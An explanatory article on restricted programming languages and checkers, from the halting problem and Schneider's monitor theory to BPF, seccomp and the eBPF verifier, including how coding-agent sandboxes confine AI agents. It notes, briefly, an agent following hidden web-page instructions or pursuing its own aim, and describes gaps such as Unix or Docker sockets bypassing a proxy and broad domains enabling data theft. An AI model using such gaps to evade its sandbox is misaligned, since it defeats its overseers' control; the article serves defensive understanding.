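# Restricted programming languages that can be checked for safety and termination before they run, and their use for guarding learned systems

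## What a language gives up so that its programs can be checked

A restricted programming language is a language or virtual machine that leaves out certain features so that a second program, the checker, can accept or reject any program written in it without running it. The language may leave out backward jumps, loops with no fixed end, or free access to memory. Operating systems have relied on this idea since at least 1993, when a packet filter (code that decides which network messages an application receives) ran small programs from users inside the kernel, the core of the system, where one endless loop could freeze the whole machine. As of 2026, a newer use of some restricted languages is to control which tool calls an AI agent may make. A tool call is the agent's request to run an outside function, such as a payment or a file operation.

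An agent built on a language model is a learned system, which means its behaviour comes from training, and nobody can yet prove what it will do by reading its weights. The code around it is easier to check. A monitor, or guard code, watches another system while it runs and can block or replace its actions. If engineers write the monitor in a restricted language, a checker can prove some of the monitor's properties before anyone relies on it. How much guard code can be written this way, and how much a proof about the guard establishes about the system behind it, depends partly on engineering and partly on some old results about what programs can determine about other programs.

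### Why no checker gets every program right

The halting problem is to find a method that decides, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops on that input. No such method exists, by an argument that goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936. If a function `halts(p, i)` always correctly returned whether program `p` stops on input `i`, someone could use it to write a program called `contrary` that takes the text of a program `p`, calls `halts(p, p)`, loops forever if the answer is yes, and stops if the answer is no. When run on its own text, `contrary` would stop exactly when `halts` returned no, so `halts` would be wrong in at least this case.

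Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Rice's theorem covers every property that depends on what a program computes rather than on its text, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. No program can decide such a property for all programs. One example is whether a guard program ever approves a payment. Given any program `a` and input `i`, one can write a guard that runs `a` on `i`, ignores the result, and then approves the payment. That guard approves a payment if and only if `a` stops on `i`, so a perfect checker for "never approves a payment" would solve the halting problem.

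Both theorems apply only to a checker that handles every program and is always right, whether it accepts or rejects. They do not rule out a checker that may err in one direction. A sound checker never accepts a program that violates the property it checks, but it rejects some safe programs because it cannot establish that they are safe. In a language that can express every computation, any sound checker for termination (the property that a program stops on every input) fails to accept infinitely many programs that do stop. A better analysis can accept more of these programs, although no analysis can accept them all.

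Restricting a language means choosing in advance which safe programs will be rejected. "No backward jumps" is a rule about the text of a program, so Rice's theorem does not apply to it, and a few lines of code can enforce it. The rule rejects every program with a loop, including the harmless ones, but programmers know this before they start writing and do not have to guess whether an analysis will accept their code.

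A checker's guarantee also depends on a trusted base, meaning everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. This includes the checker's own code and the compiler that turns an accepted program into machine instructions. For a monitor, it also includes the source of its inputs. Even if a checker's method is sound, a bug in the checker's code can let through programs that the method excludes.

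### Four ways to make sure a program stops

The bluntest way is to let jumps go forward only. A packet filter might look like this, where accepting or rejecting ends the program:

```
1  if port = 22, jump to 3
2  reject the packet
3  accept the packet
```

The checker confirms that every jump goes to a later instruction. Each instruction then runs at most once, so a program of *n* instructions stops after at most *n* steps.

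Loops can come back in if the number of repetitions is settled when the loop begins. Albert Meyer and Dennis Ritchie, the latter better known for the C language and Unix, formulated a small language called LOOP on this principle in 1967. Its programs work on registers that hold whole numbers from zero upwards, and can clear a register, copy one, or add one to it. The only control structure repeats a block as many times as the number in a given register. With `z` starting at zero, this program multiplies `x` by `y`:

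```
LOOP y:
    LOOP x:
        add 1 to z
```

In the LOOP language, the machine reads the register that sets a loop's number of repetitions once, on entering the loop, so later changes to the register don't affect that number. Every LOOP program therefore stops. LOOP programs compute exactly the primitive recursive functions, a class that logicians had studied long before and that contains nearly all the functions of ordinary arithmetic.

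Functional languages, which define functions by equations and have no loops, get the same effect from recursion on ever smaller data:

```
sum : list of numbers -> number
sum (empty)        = 0
sum (first, rest)  = first + sum(rest)
```

The function calls itself only on `rest`, which is a piece of the list it received, and lists are finite, so the recursion must end. In *Elementary Strong Functional Programming*, Turner (1995) proposed a language in which a function may call itself only on a syntactic component of its argument. A compiler can check this from the program text, without a proof from the programmer. The approach was later called total functional programming, where "total" means that every function returns a result for every input.

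The more general version of the idea uses a measure that must decrease at every step. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers repeatedly subtracts the smaller from the larger until they are equal. Each subtraction shrinks only one of the numbers, but it always reduces their sum, and a positive whole number cannot keep decreasing forever. Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians also write machine-checked proofs, uses both versions. It tries recursion on the components of each parameter of a function, and it searches for a measure that decreases at every recursive call. If that search fails, the programmer can write the termination proof by hand, according to Lean's *Well Founded Recursion*. A programmer can also opt out by marking a function as "partial" or "unsafe". Lean requires a termination proof for all other functions because, in its logic,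 a function that never returned could serve as a proof of anything.

Lean also provides an example of false rejection. The chapter *構造的再帰(Structural Recursion)*, from a Japanese translation of the Lean manual, contains a function that counts down from *n*. It tests whether *n* equals zero and, if not, calls itself on *n* − 1. The test and the subtraction ensure that the function stops. Lean still rejects it, because the automatic search finds neither a component of *n* in the recursive call nor a proof that *n* − 1 is less than *n*. Lean accepts the function after a small change to its definition.

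Metering, the remaining way, puts almost no restriction on the program. The machine gives it a budget of steps and stops it when the budget is spent:

```
budget = 10000
while budget > 0 and the program has not finished:
    run one step; budget = budget - 1
```

Ethereum, a blockchain whose participants all run one another's programs, charges a fee called gas for each instruction and aborts a program that runs out. Metering always works, but it guarantees less than the other three. A program with only forward jumps always finishes and gives an answer, while a metered program may be cut off before it does. If a metered program decides whether to allow a payment, someone must settle beforehand how to treat an unfinished decision.

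An algorithm can be written in a restricted language if its running time has a computable upper bound. The programmer adds an extra argument as a step counter, which starts at the bound and decreases at each recursive call, so the program satisfies the rule of recursion on smaller data. The method is ugly, and Turner calls it a "sledge-hammer approach".

### Safe memory, stopping, stopping soon, and being right

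A checker might establish several properties that people often confuse. Memory safety means that a program reads and writes only the memory it is allowed to. Termination means that the program eventually stops. A bound on its running time is a stronger property than termination, but is useful only if the bound is small. None of these properties guarantees that the program does what its author intended.

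WebAssembly, a low-level code format that web browsers download and run, guarantees memory safety but not termination. Its checker validates a program in a single fast pass. An accepted program then touches no memory outside what it has declared, and according to WebAssembly's *Soundness*, every function call gives a result of the right type "if it does not trap or diverge". Trapping means aborting with an error, and diverging means running forever. The checker allows endless loops, so anyone who needs a WebAssembly program to stop must add something else, such as a meter. W3C's *WebAssembly Specification* notes that no program can break WebAssembly's memory model, but code compiled from an unsafe language can still corrupt its own data within the memory it is allowed to use.

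A program can be guaranteed to terminate and still take too long to be useful. For example, a program with a few nested LOOP instructions can set *J* to 1 and then replace *J* with 2 to the power *J* a total of *N* + 1 times. It stops for every *N*, but the result has 19,729 digits for *N* = 4, and for *N* = 5 the number of digits is a number nearly 20,000 digits long. No physical computer could write out that result, so a proof that the program terminates would be correct but of no practical use. Allowing only forward jumps gives a more useful guarantee, because a program then executes at most as many instructions as it contains.

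A total language can even make it harder to write a program that does what its programmer meant. Turner's design requires every basic operation to return a value on every input, so it sets 0 / 0 = 0. Suppose a guard divides an account's number of disputed payments by its total number of payments and approves when the ratio is low. For an account with no payments, the guard computes 0 / 0, gets 0, and approves. The guard stops promptly and accesses no forbidden memory, but its programmer probably never considered this case.

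Even when a program is certain to terminate, other questions about it can be undecidable. Consider a LOOP program that takes a number *x*, simulates some other program for *x* steps, and returns 1 if the other program has stopped by then and 0 if it has not. This program always terminates, but deciding whether it returns 1 for any *x* is the halting problem for the program it simulates. A designer who wants a machine to answer questions like "can this rule ever approve such a request?" therefore has to restrict the language more than termination requires. If programs have no loops and inputs are limited in size, there are only finitely many cases, so every question about a program's answers is decidable in principle.

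### What the restriction costs

A language in which every program terminates cannot express every terminating program, and one that it cannot express is its own interpreter. The proof resembles Turing's. If the interpreter could be written in the language, so could a function that takes a program *p*, runs *p* on *p*'s own text, and adds one to the result. Applied to its own text, that function would have to return a number one greater than the number it returns. An ordinary language avoids the contradiction because the computation never ends, but in a language where every program terminates it must end, so the interpreter cannot be written in it.

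A more concrete example is the Ackermann function, which always stops but grows too fast for any LOOP program to compute. Each extra level of nested loops allows faster growth, but any given program has a fixed number of levels, and the Ackermann function eventually grows faster than any fixed number allows. This limit depends on the language. Turner points out that once functions can take other functions as arguments, recursion on smaller data can compute the Ackermann function, along with every function that first-order arithmetic can prove total, a result due to Kurt Gödel.

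Almost nobody runs into these limits in practice. If an ordinary machine can compute a function within a primitive recursive number of steps, the function is itself primitive recursive, because a LOOP program can calculate that number and then simulate the machine for that many steps. Functions outside the class therefore take extremely long to compute. *A Characterization of Turing Machines* (2025) presents theorems that place the satisfiability problem (whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true) inside the class, along with every other problem in NP, the large family of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. NP includes some of the hardest problems that working programmers meet.

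Opinions differ more on whether the programs come out short and natural. In Turner's experience, around 80% of the algorithms programmers ordinarily write already fit his rule, and many others fit after a change of data structure. Quicksort does not fit, but a version that builds a tree and then walks through it does, and it makes exactly the same comparisons. Raising a number to the power *n* by repeatedly halving *n* fits once the function takes *n* as a list of binary digits. Turner conceded that Euclid's algorithm is hard to express naturally. He concluded that computing had chosen "universality" over "security" at the start, and that "it may be time to reconsider this decision."

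The programming-language theorist Robert Harper used the same greatest common divisor example to argue the other side in *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* (2014). In a language where recursion can only go down by one, he argued, a programmer can build libraries that imitate other patterns of recursion, but those libraries contain a timer that counts down by ones and slows the program. Harper granted that a better total language could avoid this particular waste. His main argument was the size theorem that Manuel Blum proved in 1967. For any total language and any blow-up factor, even 2 to the power 2 to the power *n*, there is a function whose shortest program in that language is larger, by that factor, than its shortest program in an unrestricted language. Roughly, this is because a program in a total language has to contain a proof of its own termination, and some short programs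 stop for very complicated reasons.

The theorem shows only that a bad case exists, so one can reply that it will never come up. Harper answered that fixing the permitted termination arguments in advance is "tempting fate". He cited the Collatz procedure, which halves an even number and replaces an odd number *n* by 3*n* + 1. It takes only a few lines of code, but whether it always terminates had been an open problem for decades when he wrote. For guard code, the first reply still seems fairly strong to me, because ordinary rules, such as comparing an amount with a limit or looking a name up in a list, need no deep argument for why they stop. The Euclid example is a better warning, since it is a short and useful program that a simple rule excludes.

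A language can also keep the termination proof out of the running code, though someone still has to find the proof. According to Harper, the proof system NuPRL stores it "off to the side", where it may be large but does not slow the program. Lean similarly compiles a function from its plain recursive definition and justifies termination separately.

### What a monitor can enforce

The properties discussed so far belong to the guard's own code. What a guard can impose on another system depends on the distinction between safety and liveness properties. A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens, such as an agent paying out more than its limit. If a run violates it, the violation occurs at a definite moment and nothing later can repair it. A liveness property is a requirement that something good eventually happens, for example that every customer who pays eventually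 receives the goods. No observer can point to a moment at which a run has violated this requirement, because the goods may still arrive.

Termination is a liveness property. However long a program has been running, it may stop at the next step, so watching it can never show that it will run forever. Metering replaces termination with a safety property, such as "never takes more than 10,000 steps", which a simple counter can enforce.

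In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider proved that any monitor that observes a target system's steps and halts it when it is about to break a policy can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor has information about the steps taken so far and the step about to occur, but not about later steps or other runs the target might have produced.

The proof follows from three conditions on the monitor. It must evaluate each run separately from other runs. It must treat every bad beginning as final, because the target might stop before any later step could correct the violation. And it must reject a bad run after finitely many steps, since otherwise it never rejects it. A policy that meets these conditions is, by definition, a safety property.

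Schneider's simplest example forbids sending messages after reading a file. The monitor starts in the state "no file read yet" and moves to the state "file read" when the target reads a file. The second state has no transition for a send, so the monitor halts a target that attempts one. His example from commerce shows a limit of the method. After a customer pays, a monitor can forbid the seller to do anything except deliver, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because a seller who stops acting has violated nothing that the monitor can detect.

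A monitor also cannot determine from a single run whether a program leaks a secret, because that depends on how the output would have differed had the secret been different. It can only enforce a stricter rule that happens to prevent the leak, and stricter rules also block harmless behaviour. In the extreme case, a monitor that forbids everything enforces every safety property. "Nobody waits longer than ten seconds for this resource" is a safety property, but a monitor cannot enforce it by halting the target, because time keeps passing. It can enforce a limit measured in execution steps, which stop when the target is halted. Basin (2012) later refined the theory by separating the actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

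The theorem does not cover two kinds of mechanism. A monitor that can insert its own actions, or suppress one action and let the target continue, can enforce some properties beyond safety. Schneider also excluded compilers and theorem provers from his class, because they read the target's text and so have information about all its possible runs. A checker can use that information to establish that a guard always terminates, which cannot be done by observing runs. The text of a learned system is a large set of trained numbers, so this kind of analysis is mostly unavailable at present, and a guard has to rely on the steps it can observe.

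Schneider also stated the assumptions behind enforcement, which belong in the trusted base of any guard. The target must be unable to alter the monitor's state or rules. The monitor must receive every relevant step correctly. It also needs enough memory for whatever its policy requires it to remember, which in theory can grow without limit, though he saw no sign that real policies need much. The terms in the rule must match what actually happens. "No send after a file read" protects the file only if the monitor's definition of a send covers every way a message can leave, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target". An agent that can run arbitrary shell commands has many ways to send a message.

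## Packet and system-call filters whose jumps only go forward

A network monitor usually runs as an ordinary process outside the kernel, so the kernel has to copy packets to it. Most monitors need only a small part of the traffic, and copying the rest wastes time. *The BSD Packet Filter* (McCanne and Jacobson, 1992) described BPF, a system that avoids most of this copying. The monitor gives the kernel a small program, which the kernel runs on each packet before copying anything. The program returns the number of bytes to copy. On the paper's test workstation, BPF spent about 5 microseconds on a packet that the filter rejected, whatever the packet's size. Sun's existing system copied packets before filtering them, and took about 450 microseconds to reject a large one.

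The idea of running users' small programs in the kernel was more than a decade old when BPF appeared. Carnegie Mellon and Stanford completed a packet filter with its own interpreter in 1980. It could read a packet only at fixed positions, so it could not handle headers of varying length. BPF removed that limit and ran 1.5 to 20 times faster on the same traffic.

### The machine and its instructions

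The BPF machine has an accumulator for arithmetic and comparisons, an index register called `x`, a small scratch memory, and a program counter that holds the position of the current instruction. Every instruction has the same layout:

```
opcode: 16 bits    jt: 8 bits    jf: 8 bits
k: 32 bits
```

The opcode selects the operation, and `k` holds a constant, such as a position in the packet or a number to compare with. A conditional jump skips `jt` instructions if its comparison is true and `jf` if it is false, counting from the next instruction. Both are unsigned numbers from 0 to 255, so a conditional jump cannot go backward. The unconditional jump takes its offset from the 32-bit `k` field, so the checker has to confirm that it goes forward.

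This restriction barely limits what BPF had to do. A filter is a yes-or-no function of one packet, and one can draw it as a flow chart in which each box tests a field and no path returns to an earlier box. The boxes of any such chart can be listed in an order that makes every jump go forward. McCanne and Jacobson chose the flow chart mainly for speed. Their filter for all packets to or from a given host, under three protocols, needs at most five comparisons and three on average, while the older design evaluated seven comparisons and six logical operations every time. None of the five design constraints in their paper concerns termination. The safety argument appears in a source-code comment, which NetBSD's *bpf_filter.c* (1993) preserves: without a check, "a bogus program could easily crash the system."

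### A filter checked by hand

The following filter accepts only TCP packets carried over IPv4 on an Ethernet network. IPv4 is the older of the internet's two addressing schemes, and TCP is the protocol on top of it that most applications use to exchange data.

```
0  ldh [12]           load the two bytes at position 12, the packet type
1  jeq #0x800, 0, 3   IPv4? if not, skip 3 instructions
2  ldb [23]           load the byte at position 23, the protocol number
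3  jeq #6, 0, 1       TCP? if not, skip 1 instruction
4  ret #65535         accept, and copy up to 65,535 bytes
5  ret #0             reject
```

The checker, a routine of about forty lines called `bpf_validate`, goes through a program once, from top to bottom. It is supposed to enforce these rules:

- Every jump must land on a later instruction inside the program. For a jump at position *i*, the checker adds the offset to *i* + 1 and compares the sum with the program's length. Instruction 1 can lead to 2 or 5, and instruction 3 to 4 or 5. All are below 6, so both jumps pass.
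- Every scratch address must exist. The address is a constant in the instruction, so one comparison settles the matter. This filter uses no scratch memory.
- No instruction may divide by the constant zero. When the divisor is in `x`, its value depends on the packet, so the interpreter tests it during the run and rejects the packet if it is zero.
- The last instruction must be a return. Otherwise the machine could continue past the end of the program and execute whatever happened to lie next in memory.

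The kernel also limits the program's length before it calls this routine, to 4,096 instructions in the case of Linux.

As with the three-line filter earlier, the program counter increases at every step, so a program of *n* instructions terminates after at most *n* steps.

Here a TCP packet takes five steps and a packet of another type takes three. Compiled filters can come close to the bound too. *Safety Checking of Kernel Extensions* (Metz, 2000) lists the 17 instructions that a compiler produced for "ip host 127.0.0.1 and udp port 42", and the longest path through them executes 16. The proof bounds the number of instructions but not the time they take. The kernel may store one packet in a chain of buffers, and a single load instruction then has to follow the chain to find its data.

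Changing instruction 3 to `jeq #6, 0, 2` makes its false branch jump to instruction 4 + 2 = 6, which does not exist. The checker then rejects the whole program, even though the filter would still have handled every TCP packet correctly.

### Errors in a forty-line checker

The 1993 NetBSD code does not fully enforce its own rules. It tests whether a jump goes past the end of the program but not whether an unconditional jump goes backward, and in that version `k` can be negative. So this program passes:

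```
0  jmp -1
1  ret #1
```

Instruction 0 jumps to 1 − 1 = 0, which is less than 2, so the checker accepts the program. The first packet to arrive would then put the kernel into an endless loop, which the forward-jump rule is meant to prevent.

The same routine checks scratch addresses in instructions that load or store the accumulator, but not in those that load or store `x`. An instruction that stores `x` in slot 1,000 would therefore write far outside the scratch memory, into other parts of the kernel's stack.

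The checker's test for division by zero lacks a pair of parentheses, so under C's precedence rules the condition holds for any instruction whose `k` field is zero, including the ordinary `ret #0` that rejects a packet. The routine then returns without specifying a value, and C does not define what the caller receives. Whether the checker accepted a normal filter could therefore depend on what the compiler had left in a register. The checker also never examined the instructions after that point.

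Programmers later fixed these parts of the code. The version in libpcap, a packet-capture library that NetBSD also distributes, covers both registers, tests division correctly and rejects unknown opcodes. DragonFly BSD's *bpf_filter.c* has its own commit titled "Fix the division by zero check in bpf_validate()". A few extra comparisons were enough because the mistakes were in the code, not the rule. Still, they show that the trusted base can contain errors even when the checker is only forty lines long, which is about as small as a checker gets. A reader can find all three errors in an afternoon, but could hardly check the much larger eBPF checker that quickly. eBPF is the successor language in Linux, and it eventually allowed some loops.

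### What the filters cannot express, and what waits until the packet arrives

IPv6 provides a practical example of false rejection. An IPv6 packet can carry a chain of extra headers between the address and the TCP data. Each header gives the type of the next one, so a program has to follow the chain to its end to find the TCP header. A loop is the natural way to do this. It would always stop, because each header takes up at least eight bytes and the position soon passes the end of the packet. But the checker rejects it because it needs a backward jump. A programmer can copy the loop body four or five times and give up on longer chains, or leave the search out of the kernel.

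The libpcap developers deliberately made their copy of the checker allow backward jumps outside the kernel, and the library's "protochain" operation uses such jumps to follow a packet's headers. The kernel has to hand over the packets before this filter can run, which brings back the copying that BPF was designed to avoid. Endless loops are less serious outside the kernel, because an ordinary process can hang without stopping the whole machine.

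A search for a word anywhere in a packet runs into the same limit. A rule that depends on earlier packets, such as "accept at most ten per second", does too, though here the reason is that the filter's scratch memory lasts for only one run.

The checker cannot verify that a load stays inside the packet, because packets vary in length and the load's position may depend on packet data. For example, to find a TCP port number, a filter reads the length of the IP header from the packet, puts it in `x`, and loads from position `x` + 16. The interpreter therefore checks each of these loads when it runs, and if one goes past the end of the packet, it stops the filter and rejects the packet. In the TCP filter above, a damaged packet that is marked as IPv4 but has only 20 bytes is rejected at instruction 2.

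These run-time checks take time. Metz tried to avoid them by writing a checker for short programs in x86 machine code, the language of most desktop processors. To prove memory accesses safe in advance, he assumed that every packet sat in a buffer of exactly 8,192 bytes. The kernel would have had to copy packets into such buffers first, so his proofs were easier partly because he had brought back the work of copying.

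The checker also doesn't test whether a filter accepts the packets its writer intended. McCanne and Jacobson develop an example filter meant to accept packets for one TCP port. A five-instruction version finds the port number and compares it. This version satisfies all the rules and is safe for the kernel to run, but it would also accept a packet of another protocol, or a later fragment of a split packet, if the right number happened to be at that position. The correct version, which is also safe, has eleven instructions because it first tests for IPv4, TCP and the first fragment.

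### The same language as a guard on system calls

A process must make a system call to the kernel to open a file, start another program or use the network. Seccomp, a Linux facility, lets a process install a BPF filter that runs before each of its system calls. The kernel rejects invalid filters, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*. The filter uses the 1992 instruction format, but instead of a packet it reads a small fixed record containing the system call's number, its arguments as raw numbers, and some other data, including the processor architecture. rahalkar.dev's *Seccomp-BPF* (2026) builds a filter by hand that lets a process only read its standard input, write to its standard output and error channels, and exit.

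A simplified filter for x86-64 processors that allows new sockets (the endpoints of connections) only if they are Unix sockets, which connect processes on the same machine, looks like this:

```
0  ld [4]             load the architecture
1  jeq #x86-64, 0, 5  if it is another one, go to 7
2  ld [0]             load the call number
3  jeq #41, 0, 2      a request for a socket? if not, go to 6
4  ld [16]            load the first argument, the kind of socket
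5  jeq #1, 0, 1       a Unix socket? if not, go to 7
6  ret ALLOW
7  ret ERRNO          refuse the call and return an error
```

Instructions 0 and 1 check the architecture, which matters because the same number can stand for different system calls under different calling conventions. The kernel documentation describes forgetting this check as the biggest pitfall in using seccomp. A filter without it can terminate every time and still let the forbidden call through under another number.

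Besides allowing or refusing a system call, a filter can kill the process or a single thread, send the process a signal, log the call and let it continue, or pass the decision to another program. If several filters apply, the kernel takes the strictest result, so adding a filter can tighten the restrictions but never loosen them. Child processes inherit the filters.

In Schneider's terms, a filter that kills the process is a monitor that halts its target, and one that returns an error suppresses a single action and lets the target continue. But a single seccomp filter cannot enforce his example policy, which forbids sending after a file has been read, because the filter keeps no state between calls. A cooperative process could read the file and then install a second filter that forbids sending. That works for a program whose author wants to limit the damage from bugs, but it is of little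 use against a program that is already trying to send the file.

Seccomp filters also cannot inspect file paths. When a process opens a file, the system call's argument is only a pointer, the address of the path in the process's memory, and BPF has no instruction that follows a pointer. Requests to open `notes.txt` and a file of passwords can therefore look identical to the filter, while two requests for the same file can look different.

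The lack of an instruction for following pointers prevents a time-of-check-to-time-of-use attack. If the filter could read the path and approved `notes.txt`, another thread of the same process could overwrite the path before the kernel read it again to open the file. The kernel would then open a file the filter had never checked. Raw arguments are not exposed to this attack because they reach the filter as numbers, not as references to memory that can still change.

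When a decision depends on a path, a seccomp filter can pass the call to a supervisor, an ordinary program that can read the process's memory. According to the kernel documentation, the supervisor should copy the path before making any decision about it. It can then open the file using its own copy and hand the open file to the process. This makes finer rules possible, but the supervisor can contain loops, and `bpf_validate` does not check it.

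System call filtering is meant to reduce the part of the kernel that a process can reach. The kernel documentation states that it "isn't a sandbox", and sandbox developers are expected to combine it with other tools.

### Seccomp filters around coding agents

Developers of AI coding agents now use seccomp to restrict the commands their agents run. OpenAI's Codex writes shell commands and runs them on the user's computer. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, these commands have no network access by default and can write only to the current workspace, and on Linux the sandbox uses "bwrap plus seccomp". Bwrap is short for bubblewrap, a tool that gives a process a restricted view of the file system. According to *codex-linux-sandbox*, OpenAI's documentation for the Linux component, seccomp is the network filter and also blocks system calls that would let one process read or change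 another's memory.

This division of labour suits seccomp's BPF filters, which can read a system call's numeric arguments but cannot follow pointers. The kind of socket is a number, so a filter can refuse internet sockets in a few instructions. A file path is passed as a pointer, so bubblewrap has to handle files. The destination of a connection is also passed as a pointer, so a seccomp filter can forbid all connections but cannot allow one website and block another.

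For users who want to allow some websites, Codex sends traffic through a proxy, a separate program that checks destinations. In this mode the seccomp filter instead permits internet sockets, whose traffic can leave only through the proxy, and blocks new Unix sockets. A command could otherwise use Unix sockets to bypass the proxy through other programs on the same machine. Anthropic warns of this danger in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code. A command with access to the socket of Docker, a program that manages containers, can effectively control the host.

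Claude Code's sandbox also restricts files and sends network traffic through a proxy. Anthropic publishes the underlying package, sandbox-runtime, as open source. The sandbox's user documentation names bubblewrap as the Linux mechanism but does not specify whether the sandbox also uses a seccomp filter. *landstrip 0.9.0*, another sandbox with a seccomp filter, can allow Unix sockets by path, but a separate process has to check the path. That check does not cover sockets without a path in the file system.

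A system-call filter is harder to evade by rewording than a rule about the text of a command. An agent forbidden to run the download tool `curl` could write a few lines of Python that do the same thing, but both programs need a system call to get a socket from the kernel. OpenAI emphasises that every process a command starts stays inside the same boundary. The filter applies equally whether the model made a mistake, followed instructions that an attacker had hidden in a web page, or had some aim of its own.

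The guarantee covers only code that runs under the filter. In Claude Code, the sandbox applies to shell commands and the processes they start, but not to the built-in file tools or the feature that controls the user's screen. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it, although administrators can make this a hard failure. When a command fails because of the sandbox, the agent may also ask to rerun it outside the sandbox, subject to the normal permission rules. Codex has a setting that removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts.

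Claude Code's proxy allows or blocks requests by domain name and does not read encrypted traffic, so Anthropic cautions that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can open a path for stolen data. Inside the workspace, deleting a temporary file takes the same system call as deleting the only copy of a week's work, so a seccomp filter has to treat the two alike. To tell them apart, a guard needs to judge a command by its effects on particular files.

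## How Linux came to accept loops in kernel programs

The 1992 packet filter allows only forward jumps, so it cannot follow a long chain of IPv6 headers. It also keeps no data from one packet to the next. Its successor eBPF, which entered Linux with version 3.18 in 2014, eventually removed both limits. An eBPF program has eleven 64-bit registers, a small stack, and tables called maps that keep data between runs. It can also call helper functions, which are ordinary kernel functions that developers have made available to it. Companies use eBPF to route network traffic, trace running software and choose which process runs next.

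The kernel compiles an accepted program into machine code and runs it with hardly any further checks. This makes eBPF fast, according to eBPF Docs' *Verifier*, but a bad program that gets through can corrupt memory or hang the machine. The checker, which Linux developers call the verifier, grew from about 2,000 lines of code in 2014 to more than 22,000 in version 6.11 ten years later. It simulates a program instead of applying a few rules to its text, so it is much harder to predict whether it will accept the program. In *bpf*, a change to the kernel's documentation, the eBPF maintainer Starovoitov (2019) told users that the only way to find out is to try to load the program.

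### How the verifier decides

According to the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier*, the verifier checks a program in two steps. The first step determines which instructions can follow which. It rejects programs with unreachable instructions, and for years it also rejected every loop. The second step starts at the first instruction and follows the possible paths, recording what each register and stack slot could contain at each point.

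The record includes the kind of value each register holds. At the start, register `r1` holds a pointer to the context, a structure that describes the packet or event. A program may not read a register before something has written to it. Adding two pointers gives a plain number, which the program cannot use as an address. Looking up a key in a map gives a pointer that is null if the map has no such key, so the program must test for null before it follows the pointer.

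For plain numbers, the verifier keeps an interval, which gives the smallest and largest possible value, and a record of known bits, which marks each binary digit as 0, 1 or unknown. Suppose a program uses a byte from a packet to choose one of eight array elements, each eight bytes long:

```
                               interval    last eight bits
0  x = a byte of the packet    0 to 255    ????????
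1  x = x & 7                   0 to 7      00000???
2  x = x * 8                   0 to 56     00???000
3  p = start of array + x
4  read 8 bytes at p
```

The array occupies bytes 0 to 63. The value of `x` comes from the packet and is unknown before the program runs, but masking it with 7 clears all but its last three bits. The read therefore starts no later than byte 56 and ends no later than byte 63, so the verifier accepts it. With a mask of 15, the read could start at byte 120, and the verifier would reject the program even if its author knew that real packets never have a value above 7 in that position.

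A comparison can bound a value as well as a mask can. If a program exits whenever `x` is greater than 7, the verifier continues along the other branch with the interval 0 to 7. When both outcomes are possible, it follows both paths and keeps a separate record for each. For example, if a register holds a value between 10 and 30 and the program tests whether it is greater than 20, the verifier records 21 to 30 on one path and 10 to 20 on the other.

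Neither the interval nor the known bits fully describe the possible values of `x`. The interval 0 to 56 includes 13, but the known bits rule it out because they show that `x` is a multiple of 8. This matters on machines where a read must start at certain addresses. Known bits alone cannot express "0 to 9", because 9 needs four binary digits and four unknown digits allow anything up to 15. The verifier therefore uses each record to narrow the other. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a register that lies between 2 and 6 and has the bits 01?0. It can only be 4 or 6, so the interval shrinks to 4 to 6.

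Much of this was added later. The first verifier treated each number as either a known constant or unknown (Yu, 2026, *Evolution of Value Tracking in the BPF Verifier*). A program could not index into a map value at a computed position, so the verifier would have rejected the array example.

Following every path can take a lot of computation, because each branch can double the number of paths. Vishwanathan and colleagues tested the standard verifier on a series of two-way branches, each of which set a different bit of a register. With 16 branches the verifier examined 393,224 instructions, and with 18 it stopped after passing one million.

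Pruning keeps most real programs well below that. If the verifier has already checked the rest of a program for `x` between 0 and 7, and it reaches the same instruction again with `x` between 2 and 5, it can stop there. It also ignores registers that no later instruction reads, so more states match. But an error in comparing two states could make the verifier skip a path it has never checked.

### From no loops to loops that the kernel ends

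| Linux version | What the verifier began to accept | What ends a loop |
|---|---|---|
| 3.18 (2014) | Programs of up to 4,096 instructions | No loops allowed |
| 5.2 (2019) | Longer programs, if it can check them within one million examined instructions | No loops allowed |
| 5.3 (2019) | Bounded loops | The loop's own condition, which the verifier follows pass by pass |
| 5.17 (2022) | The `bpf_loop` helper | A number of passes set at the start |
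| 6.4 (2023) | Iterators | The iterator runs out of items |
| 6.9 (2024) | `may_goto` | A limit that the kernel enforces during the run |

From the start, the verifier limited its own work as well as the program's length. It would examine at most 32,768 instructions, counting an instruction again each time another path reached it. Developers raised this limit to about 64,000, 96,000 and 128,000, and then to one million, according to *Did you know?* (2021) from Cilium, a networking project built on eBPF. Programs from users without special privileges were still limited to 4,096 instructions in length. Before Linux 5.3, programmers who wanted a loop had the compiler copy its body once for each pass.

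Starovoitov justified the last increase in the budget by the verifier's speed. On a typical machine it could now examine a million instructions in a tenth of a second, whereas specially made programs had previously taken it several seconds. The budget meters the verifier instead of the program. A program whose check exhausts the budget never runs, so it cannot stop halfway through a decision.

In April 2019, the answer in the kernel's documentation to whether eBPF could support loops safely was still "It's not clear yet." By September, version 5.3 supported them. The verifier follows a backward jump like any other. If a loop counts from 0 to 100, the verifier tracks the counter's exact value on every pass, simulates the body 100 times, and then finds that the loop condition fails. If the verifier returns to an instruction in the same state as before on the same path, it rejects the program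 because the loop might never end.

Simulating every pass through a loop uses up the budget of examined instructions. When Vishwanathan and colleagues tested a loop with a three-instruction body, *K* passes required examining 3*K* + 13 instructions. That is 313 instructions for 100 passes and 30,013 for 10,000. 350,000 passes exceed the limit, as do 10,000 passes through a loop with a 100-instruction body.

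The verifier can reject a loop of only 100 passes if the body contains a choice. Suppose each pass tests one byte of a packet and records the answer in a separate bit of a register, and the safety of a later instruction depends on those bits. The number of states then doubles on every pass, as in the series of two-way choices, and the verifier exhausts its budget before the twentieth pass. Three nested loops of 100 passes each also exhaust the budget, because the innermost body would run a million times. The verifier rejects the first program even though it might finish in a microsecond.

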